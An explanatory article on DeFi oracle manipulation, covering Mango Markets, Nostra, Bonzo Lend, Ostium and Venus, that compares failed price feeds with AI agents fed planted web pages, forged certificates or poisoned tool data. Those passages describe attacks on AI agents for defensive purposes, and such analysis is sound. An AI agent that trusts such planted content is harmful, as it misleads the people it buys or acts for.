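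*Does multi-block MEV exist?* (Stichler, 2025) examined about 4.3 million block slots from September 2022 to May 2024. Builders won fewer consecutive blocks than chance would predict from their daily market shares. Average payments rose from about 0.05 ETH for isolated blocks to about 0.08 ETH per block in runs of nine, but within a run, payments rose only slightly for later blocks. Stichler concluded that builders were not systematically using multi-block strategies, perhaps because a builder who sets up an opportunity in one block can lose the next auction.

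The finding depends partly on the method. When Stichler used monthly market shares, long runs were more common than chance would predict, and Stichler attributes the excess to changes in market share within the month. The data omit about 10% of blocks and any private deals between validators and builders. A lender can lose everything to one successful manipulation, which would not show up in statistics on millions of blocks.

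The most recent analysis, *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026), also describes systematic multi-block profit-taking as weak in Ethereum today. However, a validator who holds the last few blocks of a 32-block round can skip some of them and so choose among several possible draws for a later round. In the paper's model, the prospect of a large profit from consecutive blocks strengthens the incentive to do this, and penalties for skipped blocks can remove that incentive. The danger could grow if Ethereum changes how it auctions blocks, since some proposals would let one party secure several in advance.

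### Delaying a price and suspending a feed

MakerDAO, a lending platform now called Sky, uses a delay instead of a time-weighted average. Its Oracle Security Module holds each new collateral price in a queue, normally for an hour, before the lending contracts use it. According to Sky's *OSM (Oracle Security Module)*, the delay allows time to detect an attack and react. Authorised people can stop the queued price, and emergency shutdown is available in the worst case. Sky's *Security Mechanisms* adds that the delay gives borrowers time to add collateral or repay debt before a lower price takes effect.

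An average automatically reduces the effect of a false price, whereas a delay only helps if someone notices the price before it takes effect. Had Inverse used such a delay, the price of $20,926 would have been held before anyone could borrow against it. It is less certain that anyone would have acted, since hardly any of the victims that Zhou and colleagues studied paused within an hour. A delay at least gives people time to respond before the loss. The drawback is that the platform lends against an old price whenever the market really moves.

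The delay can also be much shorter than an hour. The module allows an update at the start of every hour, even if the previous one came late. If someone triggers the ten o'clock update at 10:50, the price queued then can take effect at 11:00. Sky's documentation describes this as a deliberate choice, because people then know exactly when to check for a bad price. Anyone can trigger the update on time, although network congestion could prevent it.

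In *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*, Xiong, Liu and Li (2026) tested a TWAP together with a rule that automatically suspends the price feed when the spot price is more than 10% away from the TWAP. They simulated a constant-product pool of 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC. Selling 50 ETH cut the spot price from 2,000 to 888.89 USDC, a fall of 55.56%. The TWAP stayed within 5% of the original price, so the rule suspended the feed.

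The result is expected, because one block at that price moves an average over 12 or more blocks by less than 5%. The test was a simplified Python simulation on a single computer, with one pool and one size of attack. It did not include an attacker who holds the price for longer or stays below the 10% threshold. A real crash would also open a gap between the spot price and the average, so the rule would suspend the feed just when borrowers and lenders needed a current price.

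The rule also depends on a correctly calculated average. At Inverse, the manipulated spot price and the faulty TWAP were within about 1% of each other, so a 10% threshold would not have stopped the loan.

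## Mango Markets, 2022, and Nostra, 2026: prices combined from several sources

Averaging over time forces an attacker to hold a false price for longer. A lender can also combine prices from several sources at the same moment, which developers call aggregation. bZx planned to do this after its losses in 2020. Aggregation works well when one source out of many is wrong. But in October 2022, a trader moved prices on all three exchanges used to calculate a price on the platform Mango Markets. In September 2026, an attacker created a new source, and its false quote apparently went into the price that the lender Nostra used.

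### Mean and median

The mean is the sum of the reports divided by their number. The median is the middle report when they are sorted by size, or the halfway point between the middle two if there is an even number of reports. Suppose five sources report the price of a token worth $3, and an attacker makes some of them report $300.

| False reports out of five | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00 | $3 |
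| 1 | $62.40 | $3 |
| 2 | $121.80 | $3 |
| 3 | $181.20 | $300 |

A single false report can push the mean to any value. Honest sources dilute it, but the attacker can compensate by reporting a more extreme price. The median depends only on the middle of the sorted reports, so in this example a false $300 has no more effect than a false $4. As long as fewer than half the reports are false, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest ones.

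*Robust Aggregation 101*, documentation from the oracle network EO, defines the breakdown point of a method as the smallest share of malicious reports that can push the result arbitrarily far from the true value. One malicious report is enough to do this to a mean, however many reports there are. The median's breakdown point is half, so two sources tolerate no false reports, three tolerate one, five tolerate two and 21 tolerate ten. A trimmed mean falls in between. It discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, so it fails once the false reports outnumber those it discards at one end.

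More sources make a median more reliable only if their errors are independent. Suppose each source has a one in ten chance of being wrong at any moment. If the errors are independent, a majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time with three sources and 0.9% of the time with five. If the sources all copy the same market, a majority will be wrong 10% of the time, however many there are. An attacker who profits from a false price has a strong incentive to corrupt a majority at once, so sources whose errors are independent in ordinary use may not stay independent under attack.

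### How oracle networks combine reports

The large oracle networks mostly use medians. Chainlink describes combining prices at three levels. Data companies first combine prices from many exchanges. Each node operator (an organisation that runs the network's software) then takes the median of several companies' figures. Finally, the network takes the median of the operators' reports once enough have arrived, for example 14 out of 21. At least seven of those 14 reports would have to be false to push the result outside the range of the honest ones.

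Other networks add rules about which reports count. MakerDAO's *Median* describes a contract that accepts prices only from an approved list of feeds. DIA discards reports that are too old and requires a minimum number before it takes the middle one. On Pyth, each publisher submits a price and a margin of uncertainty. One goal of an early design proposal was to keep the combined price near $100 if most publishers report $100 and one reports $80.

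These rules protect mainly against a faulty or dishonest reporter. They do much less when the market itself is distorted, because honest reporters all pass on the same bad price. That may have happened in November 2025 to a Chainlink feed for wrsETH, a token backed by ETH. According to a thread that the exchange OKX reposted, the feed valued one wrsETH at about 1.7 million ETH when the correct value was about 1.06. Most nodes reported inflated values, and a minority reported the correct one.

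The thread's writer suspected that the nodes were relying on pools that a theft from the exchange Balancer had left almost empty, but could not confirm how Chainlink had set the price. The lending platform Moonwell was using the feed, and *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year* (Harrison, 2026) puts the platform's bad debt from the incident at $3.7 million.

### One buyer on three exchanges

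Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), sued the trader Avraham Eisenberg over the events of 11 October 2022. Its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) describes in detail how the price moved.

Mango let customers trade perpetual futures, contracts with no end date whose value follows the price of a token. When the price rises, the buyer gains and the seller loses the same amount. Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts with $5 million in each. He used one to buy perpetual futures on more than 400 million MNGO, Mango's own token, and the other to sell them. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2023), put the number of tokens at about 488 million, when about 500 million were in circulation. At about $0.04 per token, each position came to $19 million.

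Eisenberg's two positions cancelled out, but the selling account could lose no more than its $5 million deposit, while Mango counted the buying account's gains as collateral even though nobody had yet paid them out.

Mango's oracle averaged the price of MNGO on three exchanges. Eisenberg bought large amounts of MNGO on all three in less than half an hour.

| | Before | About 6:45 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
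| Exchange 1 | $0.04 | $0.13 |
| Exchange 2 | $0.04 | $0.45 |
| Exchange 3 | $0.04 | $0.91 |
| Mean of the three | $0.04 | $0.50 |
| Median of the three | $0.04 | $0.45 |

The price on Mango reached $0.54, slightly above this mean, probably because the published prices are approximate and were changing quickly. At that price, Mango valued the $19 million position at more than $200 million. Eisenberg used the position to withdraw $114 million in bitcoin, ether, dollar tokens and other assets, nearly everything the platform had available. When the buying stopped, MNGO fell to about $0.02.

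A median would almost certainly have made no difference, because it protects against a minority of bad sources and here every source had moved. At the median price of $0.45, perpetual futures on 488 million MNGO would have been worth about $220 million, nearly twice the amount withdrawn. Even at the lowest of the three prices, $0.13, they would have been worth about $63 million, more than three times their starting value.

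The oracle was also accurate in a narrow sense, since people were trading MNGO at those prices. In 2019, samczsun had already distinguished the rate at which a trade can go through from fair market value. Protos' *YieldBlox lending pool hit by $10M hack on Stellar* describes a similar dispute from February 2026, after a lending pool lost more than $10 million. Reflector, the company behind the pool's oracle, said it had "quoted correct prices" from an illiquid market.

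Combining prices from three exchanges gave little extra protection because MNGO traded thinly on them. On Exchange 2, Eisenberg paid a little over $75,000 for just over a million tokens, which would have cost about $40,000 at the earlier price. He therefore raised the price there more than tenfold by overpaying only about $35,000. The CFTC does not state how much the purchases on the other two exchanges cost.

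Arbitrageurs could have spoiled the plan by selling as the price rose, but too few did so in time. In an online chat that the CFTC quotes from a journalist's screenshots, Eisenberg mentioned the risk of such selling and said it was hard to know how many hidden sellers would appear.

The trading was easy to notice. Exchange 2 normally handled about 120,000 MNGO an hour, so a million in half an hour was about 17 times the usual rate. The SEC found that trading volume that day was more than 2,000% above the average of the previous ten trading days. A rule that paused lending after such a jump could have caught the attack, although it would also have paused lending after real news about the token.

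Mango's token holders, who governed the platform by vote, approved a settlement two days later. Eisenberg returned about $67 million and kept $47 million as a "bug bounty", a reward for finding a flaw. Mango's published limit for such rewards was $1 million, and its rules excluded flaws the finder had already exploited. The platform added $25 million of its own to compensate customers.

### Was it fraud?

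Eisenberg publicly called the trades "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed". The CFTC and the SEC filed civil complaints in January 2023, and federal prosecutors brought criminal charges. In April 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. For the two commodities convictions, his reason was that prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, as the law firm WeirFoulds notes, and prosecutors had not shown enough of a link to New York. This part of the ruling did not clear Eisenberg of manipulation, and the government could prosecute those two charges again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto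 Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the government had not proved that he made a false statement. *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Venable, stresses that courts rarely overturn a jury's verdict in this way.

DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* explains the judge's reasoning. Mango had no terms of service, and no evidence at trial showed that it made users promise to repay. The judge did not accept that the word "borrow" on the platform was enough to create a duty to repay. Prosecutors had also argued that Eisenberg implied the collateral was valuable by borrowing against it. The judge replied that the platform measured the collateral's value automatically, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented it.

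The ruling supports the slogan "code is law" less than this suggests. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the court judged whether the purchases on the three outside exchanges were lawful by their effect on the wider market, and did not treat Mango's code as relevant to that question.

Prosecutors appealed the acquittal and filed their arguments on 22 December 2025. They argue that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They also argue that a lending contract is no different from the software a bank uses to approve loans, and that people could change or pause Mango's software, as they did after the withdrawals. No decision on the appeal appears to have been published yet.

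The court relied heavily on the absence of terms of service, so prosecutors might have a stronger case if a platform required users to accept a duty to repay. The reasoning may also apply less readily to someone who plants a false document for an AI agent to find, because a page that invents a safety certificate contains a false statement, while Eisenberg's purchases were real trades. A court can only act after the loss, and deterrence does little against an attacker whom nobody can identify.

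### A source created for the attack

Nostra is a lending platform on Starknet, a network built on top of Ethereum. The security company Asymmetric Research describes it as one of the two largest lenders there. Nostra accepted its own token, NSTR, as collateral and priced it through an oracle called Pragma.

Approved publishers send Pragma the prices they see on exchanges and other sources, and Pragma combines these prices in two steps, as a tutorial by RareSkills explains. It first takes the median of the publishers' submissions for each source. It then combines the results across sources by a method that the lending platform can choose, such as a median, a mean or a TWAP. The first step helps protect against a publisher who misreports a source's price, but not against a source whose own price is false.

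Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) combines several researchers' reconstructions of the attack, which Nostra disclosed on 17 September 2026. The security company BlockSec found that the attacker had created a new liquidity pool for NSTR. GeckoTerminal, which tracks prices across pools, seems to have used this pool as a reference for the token because of its liquidity. A small purchase in the pool then raised the quoted price from a fraction of a cent to just over $99, and this quote appears to have entered Pragma's data.

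A researcher known as Sprunky decoded the prices that Pragma recorded. A normal quote from AVNU, a trading service on Starknet, came first, and the false quote arrived 10 minutes and 40 seconds later. The oracle blended the two into a price about 8,306 times the real one.

These figures fit a simple average of two prices. If the false quote was $99 and the blended price was 8,306 times the real price, the real price would be about 0.6 cents and the blended price about $49.50.

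The attacker borrowed roughly $3.5 million against NSTR that Sprunky estimated was worth about $421. Multiplying $421 by 8,306 gives the full amount borrowed, so the estimate probably leaves out any extra collateral that Nostra required. The attacker did not use a flash loan. GoPlus Security traced the attacker's NSTR purchases back to March and August, well before the pool existed.

Nostra confirmed that a manipulated oracle price had let one account borrow the money. It paused lending, borrowing, withdrawals and liquidations, and promised a post-mortem, which had not appeared by 23 September. Pragma says it had warned Nostra beforehand that the NSTR feed was high-risk, which is consistent with Nostra's statement. Until Nostra publishes its findings, the details of how the false quote got into the price come from outside researchers.

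Nostra also had an earlier warning in March 2025, when its oracle overstated the value of two other tokens about threefold. It paused borrowing against them and admitted that it had no fallback source. Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026) reports that incorrect Pragma prices on 4 September, two weeks before the NSTR attack, led to the liquidation of 47 loans on Vesu, another Starknet lender.

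### Two sources have no majority

The mean and median of two reports are both the halfway point between them, which is a reasonable estimate when the reports are close together. But Nostra's oracle had one quote of about 0.6 cents and another of about $99, with no majority to show which was wrong. The halfway point was about $49.50, a price neither source had reported.

Taking the geometric mean of the two quotes would not have fixed the price. It gives about 77 cents, which is still roughly 129 times too high. An ordinary mean would have needed more than 33,000 sources, all but one of them accurate, to bring the error down to 50%. Adding one accurate source and taking the median would have removed nearly all of the error.

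A lender with only two sources can use the lower price for collateral. At 0.6 cents, the attacker's NSTR would have supported a loan of a few hundred dollars at most. bZx followed this rule in 2020, and it failed because the attacker had moved both markets. The rule also lets someone who pushes just one source down make honest borrowers' collateral look too small and trigger liquidations.

Alternatively, the lender can stop making loans when the sources disagree by more than a set amount. Rekt criticises Nostra's oracle for blending the quotes instead of rejecting them when they were too far apart. With this rule, an attacker can halt lending by corrupting one source, and a real crash could halt it too. Even so, a temporary halt to new loans usually does less damage than lending against worthless collateral.

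Pyth publishes a margin of uncertainty with each price, which shows when its sources disagree. In its example, one publisher reports bitcoin at $52,000 ± 10 and another at $53,000 ± 20, and the combined price is $52,500 ± 500. The margin is wide because the two reports are far apart. Nostra's two quotes, combined the same way, would have given roughly $49.50 ± $49.50, and a lender could have programmed its contract to refuse a price that uncertain. The margin helps only if the contract checks it.

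Finding a third source is hard for a token like NSTR. Outside trackers valued all the NSTR in circulation at about $550,000, and a token that small has few markets whose prices are worth using. Anyone can also create another pool, so an oracle needs rules for which sources count, such as a minimum age, a minimum depth or a record of trading by many unconnected people. MakerDAO's list of approved feeds is a strict version of this, but someone has to maintain it.

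An AI agent that searches the web has the same selection problem, because its search tool chooses pages much as GeckoTerminal chooses a pool, and a web page costs less to create than a pool. One operator can also repeat a claim across many sites, as the Pravda network of websites does, so a count of agreeing pages may overstate the number of independent sources. An agent that finds only two pages, which disagree about whether a supplier has a certificate, is in the same position as Nostra's oracle, except that the agent may be able to ask the body that issues the certificate.

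### Limits that do not depend on the price

At Mango and Nostra, the loans were far larger than the total value of the token used as collateral, so no accurate valuation could have justified them. All the MNGO in circulation was worth about $20 million before the purchases, and Eisenberg withdrew $114 million, nearly six times as much. The Nostra attacker borrowed more than six times the value of all NSTR in circulation.

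A fixed cap would have limited both losses without anyone working out which price was right. If Mango had limited each account to perpetual futures on a tenth of the MNGO in circulation, the rise to $0.54 would have given an account a paper gain of about $25 million instead of well over $200 million. A trader can get around a per-account limit by opening many anonymous accounts, so the platform also needs a limit on the total. The cap has to be a number set in advance, because one calculated from the current price would rise with the false price.

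Caps also have to cover every way of adding collateral. In August 2026 an attacker repeated the Mango pattern at Moonwell, buying up the thinly traded token MAMO and borrowing against it at the inflated price. The Block's *Moonwell investigates lending market issue on Base* (2026) reports an estimated loss of about $8.7 million. Harrison reports that the attacker spent $7 million pushing up the price and lost an estimated $3.8 million reselling the tokens, which would leave a profit of nearly $5 million.

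Moonwell had a cap on MAMO collateral, but the security company QuillAudits found that the cap did not count tokens sent straight to the contract, and that the attacker had used this gap to inflate the collateral's value further. In response, Moonwell cut its caps on all new borrowing, and on deposits of MAMO and its own token, to almost nothing.

When a cap is missing or fails, the remaining option is to recover the money. White's *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* describes an attacker who pushed up the price of another thinly traded token and borrowed more than $75 million against it on the lending platform Tectonic. The attacker moved about $6 million to another blockchain before Cronos's small group of validators halted the chain for almost a day and reversed every transaction since the attack. That limited the theft, but it also undid the transactions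 of people who had nothing to do with Tectonic. A cap set beforehand affects only the lender's own customers, and it limits the loss even when the false price comes from a forged report, as at Bonzo Lend and Ostium in July 2026.

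## Bonzo Lend and Ostium, July 2026: false prices that passed verification

The attackers at Mango and Nostra had to trade in a market to create a false price. In July 2026, attackers took almost $33 million from the lender Bonzo Lend and the exchange Ostium by submitting false prices directly. Both platforms relied on price reports that were supposed to carry a digital signature from an approved source. Bonzo Lend's software accepted a report with an invalid signature. The software at Ostium worked correctly and the signature was valid, but the price was still false.

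### What a signature proves

A digital signature uses a pair of very long numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a price report, the signer's software combines the report with the private key to produce another number, the signature. Anyone can test the report and the signature against the public key. If someone changes the price from $3 to $30 after signing, the test fails. On a blockchain, a smart contract called a verifier runs this test and checks that the key belongs to an approved signer.

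A valid signature shows that someone with access to an approved private key signed this exact report. It doesn't show that the price or the time on the report is correct, because both are only what the signer wrote. If the signer makes a typing error or copies a price from a manipulated pool, the signature is still valid.

Even this limited proof depends on a verifier without mistakes and on nobody but the rightful signer being able to produce signatures.

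### A worthless signature at Bonzo Lend

Bonzo Lend runs on the Hedera blockchain. The tokens it accepted as collateral included SAUCE, then worth between one and two cents, whose price it took from the oracle network Supra. Anyone could submit a price update to Supra's contracts, which stored the new price if the verifier accepted the update's signature. Bonzo Lend read whatever price Supra's contracts had stored most recently. It did not check the signatures itself, as BlockSec's *~$36M Lost* (2026) explains, so it was exposed to any weakness in Supra's verifier.

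QuillAudits' *Bonzo Finance $9.05M Oracle Verifier Zero-Signature Exploit (Explained)* (2026) gives the times of the main events.

| 11 July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:39:53 | The attacker deposits 250 SAUCE, worth about $3 |
| 00:51:39 | Supra's verifier accepts a false price for SAUCE |
| 00:51:47 | The attacker borrows 6.63 million USDC |
| 00:51:57 | The attacker borrows 34.5 million wrapped HBAR, a token that stands for Hedera's own currency |
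| 01:36 | Supra's next regular update restores the correct price |
| 01:41 | Bonzo pauses lending |

The false price was roughly a trillion times the real one, so $3 worth of SAUCE counted as trillions of dollars and the borrowing limit had no effect. In its preliminary incident report, Bonzo put the loss at about $9.05 million, according to The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026). That figure excludes about $1 million that a second user borrowed while the false price was still in place. This user then contacted Bonzo and promised to return the money.

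The attacker's update carried what was in effect a blank signature, and the verifier ran its calculation without first checking that it had a real one. The attacker did not steal a key or break any cryptography. In its post-mortem, quoted in Rekt's *Bonzo Finance*, Supra lists three checks it has since added and states that one of them alone would have prevented the attack.

Supra's chief executive, Joshua Tobkin, said the flaw had been visible on the blockchain for two years. He suspects that someone found it with the help of AI, but Rekt treats this as unconfirmed. Bonzo had paid for audits of its own contracts, but Rekt found no record of an audit of Supra's verifier. Bonzo's bug bounty also excluded other companies' contracts. Outside reviewers may therefore never have examined the code that every SAUCE loan depended on.

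### Whether a limit on the price would have stopped the loans

QuillAudits argues that Bonzo Lend could have compared each new price with recent ones and rejected any large jump, even if its signature passed verification. QuillAudits sells security reviews and makes this argument in an advertisement for them, but the arithmetic supports it. To borrow $9.05 million against $3 of collateral, the attacker needed a price at least three million times too high. If the lending contract had rejected any price more than double the previous day's, the collateral would have counted as $6 at most.

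A more patient attacker could still exploit a limit that loose. With 150% collateral, a borrower profits by abandoning the loan once the collateral's reported price is more than 50% too high, so the limit has to be tighter than that. It also has to apply to the total change over a period such as a day, because someone who can get one forged update accepted can probably get several through, and four rises of 20% are enough to double a price.

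A second, independent source would also have exposed the false price, because SAUCE's market price never moved during the attack. The contract could have stopped lending when the two sources disagreed. Bonzo Lend used Chainlink for HBAR and USDC but only Supra for SAUCE. At Mango, more sources would have helped only if the buyer could not have moved their prices too.

Human intervention was too slow to stop the attacker, who took out both loans within 18 seconds of the false price. Bonzo paused lending 50 minutes after the false price. A quicker pause might have prevented the second user's loans, but only an automatic check in the contract could have prevented the attacker's.

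Almost any limit would have been better than none for a price a trillion times too high. Badly designed limits can also cause losses, as at Venus Protocol in May 2022, when a price feed stopped at its minimum price.

Five days after the attack, the foundation behind Bonzo announced that it would fund a full recovery for affected users, with support from the Hedera Foundation.

### A valid signature at Ostium

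Ostium is an exchange for perpetual futures on stocks, currencies, commodities and cryptocurrencies. It runs on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Ostium pays traders' profits from a vault of USDC that other users deposit in the hope of earning a return. Gold and stock indices have no market on the blockchain from which Ostium could read prices, so its contracts used signed price reports, which an outside system delivered whenever a trade needed one.

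On 15 July, an attacker opened bitcoin positions at a reported price of about $5,000 and closed them at about $60,000, close to the real price. The vault paid out the difference as profit. According to The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026), the attacker first tried this with 100 USDC and made a profit of about 898 USDC. In the largest transaction, the attacker started with roughly 1,000 USDC, increased the stake over several rounds, and extracted about 11.86 million USDC. The total loss was $23.75 million. Traders' collateral was in separate contracts, so the loss fell on the people who had funded the vault.

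On 18 July, Ostium announced that the attacker had compromised off-chain infrastructure related to its price system and submitted false reports that appeared valid. In its post-mortem of 29 July, Ostium confirmed this and said it had found no evidence of a flaw in the smart contracts or a breach of the shared accounts that control them.

BlockSec's *Newsletter* (2026) reports that the attacker could use an approved signer and a registered forwarder, a program allowed to deliver prices to the contracts. The verifier correctly identified who had signed each report, but it had no way to check whether the price was genuine.

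It is less clear how the attacker gained use of the signer. Halborn, a security company, reports that the attacker had the oracle's private key, while Ostium's published statements refer more broadly to unauthorised access. defiprime's *The Ostium Exploit* points out that the transactions cannot show which method was used. An attacker could get a valid signature either by copying the key or by getting the real signing system to sign a false report.

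### The warning about forwarders

Zellic, a security company that audited Ostium, had raised this kind of risk in a November 2025 report. In the passage Rekt's *Ostium* quotes, Zellic described how a compromised forwarder could interfere with orders and warned that its list of possible problems was incomplete. Ostium fixed the one example that Zellic had worked out. In 2019 bZx had done much the same, fixing its price feed one token at a time as samczsun reported each weakness.

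Ostium later wrote in its bug bounty rules that forwarders were "assumed to be trusted and operating correctly", so a researcher who found a way to profit from a compromised forwarder would have earned nothing for reporting it. The audits covered the smart contracts but not the systems that supplied their prices. This division is common, but at Ostium it left the most valuable target unaudited.

Ostium credits its automated monitoring with detecting the attack and preventing further withdrawals, and the monitoring may well have saved the rest of the vault. But Rekt counts only five minutes and 29 seconds from the attacker's first transaction to the last, while Ostium reported freezing its trading contracts within 60 minutes of the first transaction.

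### Checks that Ostium's contracts could have made

Ostium could have checked the price against any of the many exchanges where Bitcoin trades, which would have shown that $5,000 was more than 90% too low. The signatures were valid, so verifying them more carefully would not have helped.

Even without a second source, the contracts could have caught the error by refusing two very different prices for the same asset within one transaction. In the largest transaction, the attacker's trades all took place at a single moment, yet the contracts accepted prices of both $5,000 and $60,000 for the same asset. An attacker could respond to such a rule by spreading the trades over several transactions, but this would take longer and give the monitoring more time to work.

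A limit on price changes has to be much tighter on an exchange like this than at a lender, because perpetual futures let traders take positions many times larger than their deposit. With a position 50 times the deposit, a false rise of 2% doubles the trader's deposit. A lender that requires 150% collateral can easily absorb an error of that size. An exchange also needs a cap on how much the vault can pay out in a short period, which would limit the loss from a false price too small for the other checks to catch.

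BlockSec recommends that platforms work out the largest loss an attacker could cause by taking over any single component. For Ostium's price system, that loss was at least $23.75 million.

### Requiring several signatures

A platform can also require several signers to approve each report, but this helps only if an attacker cannot take over all of them at once. AFX Trade, another exchange on Arbitrum, lost about $24.15 million on 22 July, a week after Ostium. BlockSec reports that the attacker tricked a developer into downloading malicious code and eventually gained control of the systems that approved withdrawals. This single break-in was enough to obtain five valid signatures for a false withdrawal. Together they held 71% of the voting power, more than the required two thirds.

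Signers also need separate sources of data. In the April 2026 theft from the platform KelpDAO, the attacker compromised the servers that supplied a verifier's data. OpenZeppelin, a security company, concludes that the attack would have failed if KelpDAO had required two independent verifiers to agree. But two verifiers that read the same servers would presumably both have approved the false message.

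### Signed data for AI agents

HTTPS, the standard for secure web connections, already gives an AI agent some of this protection. It shows that a page came from the site named in its address and that nobody altered it on the way. But anyone can set up a new site with a valid certificate in minutes, so HTTPS doesn't protect the agent from false pages that someone publishes on their own site.

Content Credentials, an open standard from a coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft, goes further by attaching a signed record of a file's origin and edits to the file itself. Software can check this record even after another site republishes the file, unless someone has removed the record. Such a record is a form of provenance, a checkable account of where data came from and who changed it. The standard is mainly for photographs, video and other media, but developers could sign documents and tool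 outputs for agents in a similar way.

How much a signature would help depends on who signs. Take the agent that is looking for a supplier with a safety certificate.

| Who signs | What a valid signature shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | The supplier claims to have a certificate | The claim itself, which the supplier profits from |
| The search tool | The tool returned this page | Anything on the page |
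| The body that issues certificates | The body issued this certificate | The body may since have withdrawn it, or an attacker may have used its signing system |

The issuing body's signature is the most useful, because the body knows whether it issued the certificate and gains nothing by lying. If the agent accepted no other evidence, a supplier couldn't pass off an invented certificate. Somebody therefore has to decide whose signature counts for which kind of claim, much as MakerDAO keeps a list of approved price feeds. A strict list would stop the agent from using most of the web, because few pages are signed by anyone with authority over the facts.

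An agent's software could contain the same mistake as Supra's verifier. Ordinary code has to check the signature and reject a missing or malformed one before the language model acts on the text. A statement on the page that its contents are verified can't replace this check, because the statement is itself part of the unverified text.

The Ostium attack also has a counterpart for AI agents. Someone who can change the database behind a tool can insert a false record, and the tool will sign it like any other. In the 2026 Oracle Poisoning experiment, false data likewise reached agents through a tool they trusted.

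Checking the value is also harder for an agent than for a lending contract. Software can reject a part listed at a thousand times its usual price, but a false statement that a supplier has a certificate looks as plausible as a true one. The agent would have to look up the certificate in the issuing body's register, and a spending limit on the order would cap the loss if the register was wrong too.

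## Venus Protocol, May 2022: a price feed that stopped at its floor

Bonzo Lend and Ostium accepted prices that a simple limit would have rejected. In May 2022, the price feed used by the lending platform Venus had such a limit, and the limit led to a loss of more than $11 million. The feed did not record prices below a fixed minimum, so as the cryptocurrency LUNA collapsed, Venus kept lending against it at the last recorded price, which was soon about ten times too high.

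### What triggers a circuit breaker and what happens next

DeFi platforms use several kinds of circuit breaker.

| Circuit breaker | What triggers it | What the system does next |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the value | A price falls outside a fixed range | Rejects the price, then either keeps the last accepted one or stops lending |
| Limit on change | A price moves too far within a set period | Rejects the new price, or replaces it with the highest or lowest one allowed |
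| Comparison with a second price | Two sources, or a spot price and an average, differ by more than a set amount | Suspends the feed or stops new loans |
| Cap on borrowing or collateral | The total reaches a set amount | Refuses any more, while existing loans continue |
| Pause | A person or a monitoring program sends a command | Stops some or all functions until someone restarts them |

What a feed does after rejecting a price matters as much as its rule for rejecting one. Keeping the last accepted price works well if the rejected price was false, but if it was true, the old price becomes more wrong as the market moves. A feed also has no control over the lender that reads it, so when the feed stops updating, the lender's contract keeps using the stored price unless the contract has its own check.

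Moonwell's cap on collateral failed. In March 2026 an attacker also got around a similar cap at Venus itself, leaving about $2.15 million in bad debt, according to Rekt's *Venus Protocol* (2026).

### LUNA below the minimum

LUNA's value was tied to that of UST, a sister token meant to stay at one dollar, and both collapsed in May 2022. Venus accepted LUNA as collateral and took its price from Chainlink.

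According to the security company Ackee, the contract for a Chainlink feed of this type took the median of the node operators' reports and checked that it lay between a minimum and a maximum. If the median fell outside that range, the update failed and the previous price stayed in place. Both limits were meant to keep out "extreme erroneous values", according to earlier Chainlink documentation. Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol* gives the minimum for LUNA as $0.10.

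In its account of the incident, Venus Protocol gives the sequence for 12 May.

| Time (UTC, approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:20 | The feed stops at $0.107 while the market price keeps falling |
| 13:20 | Venus notices the gap, with LUNA trading at about $0.01 |
| 15:15 | Venus pauses the whole platform |

Two accounts deposited 230 million LUNA and borrowed about $13.5 million, according to Venus's first statement, quoted in The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022). The LUNA counted as $24.6 million of collateral at the frozen price but was worth $2.3 million at the market price, so the loans were nearly six times its value.

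Press reports put the loss at about $11 million, which is probably the difference between $13.5 million and $2.3 million. Venus later identified a third account and raised its estimate of the shortfall to about $14.2 million. The higher figure is the better estimate of Venus's loss, since the LUNA collateral was by then worth very little.

The borrowers could profit without manipulating a market, by buying LUNA cheaply on an exchange, depositing it at the frozen price and keeping what they borrowed against it. They borrowed about 55% of the collateral's reported value, so the trade became profitable once LUNA's market price fell below that share of the frozen price, or about $0.059.

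This was possible because the price limit was a minimum. A minimum protects borrowers from liquidation when a feed reports a false low price for their collateral. But when the collateral's real value falls below the minimum, the contract overvalues it and lenders are unprotected. Lenders need a maximum, because the main danger to them is a collateral price that is too high.

### Who should have stopped the lending

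Venus first announced that Chainlink had paused the feed because of extreme market conditions. Chainlink replied, in a statement quoted by The Record, that the minimum had triggered automatically, without human intervention. It said some platforms had paused their own applications early, and it had told others to do so immediately, as its documentation recommended.

Rekt argues that Chainlink should have lowered the minimum once it was clear that LUNA would not recover. Venus could also have programmed its contract to detect that the price had stopped changing. Chainlink feeds update when the price moves by more than a set percentage or when a set time has passed, so a feed that goes a long time without updating during a crash is a sign of trouble. In older developer guidance, Chainlink recommends checking that the latest price is recent and raising an alert when it comes close to the minimum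 or maximum.

The lender Blizz Finance lost more than $8.3 million in the same way. Rekt attributes Blizz's slow response to a timelock, a compulsory delay before any change to a contract takes effect. Timelocks protect users from sudden changes by a platform's managers, but this one also delayed the emergency stop. Blizz had no reserve fund and closed down. Venus planned to cover its shortfall over time from its $15 million fund.

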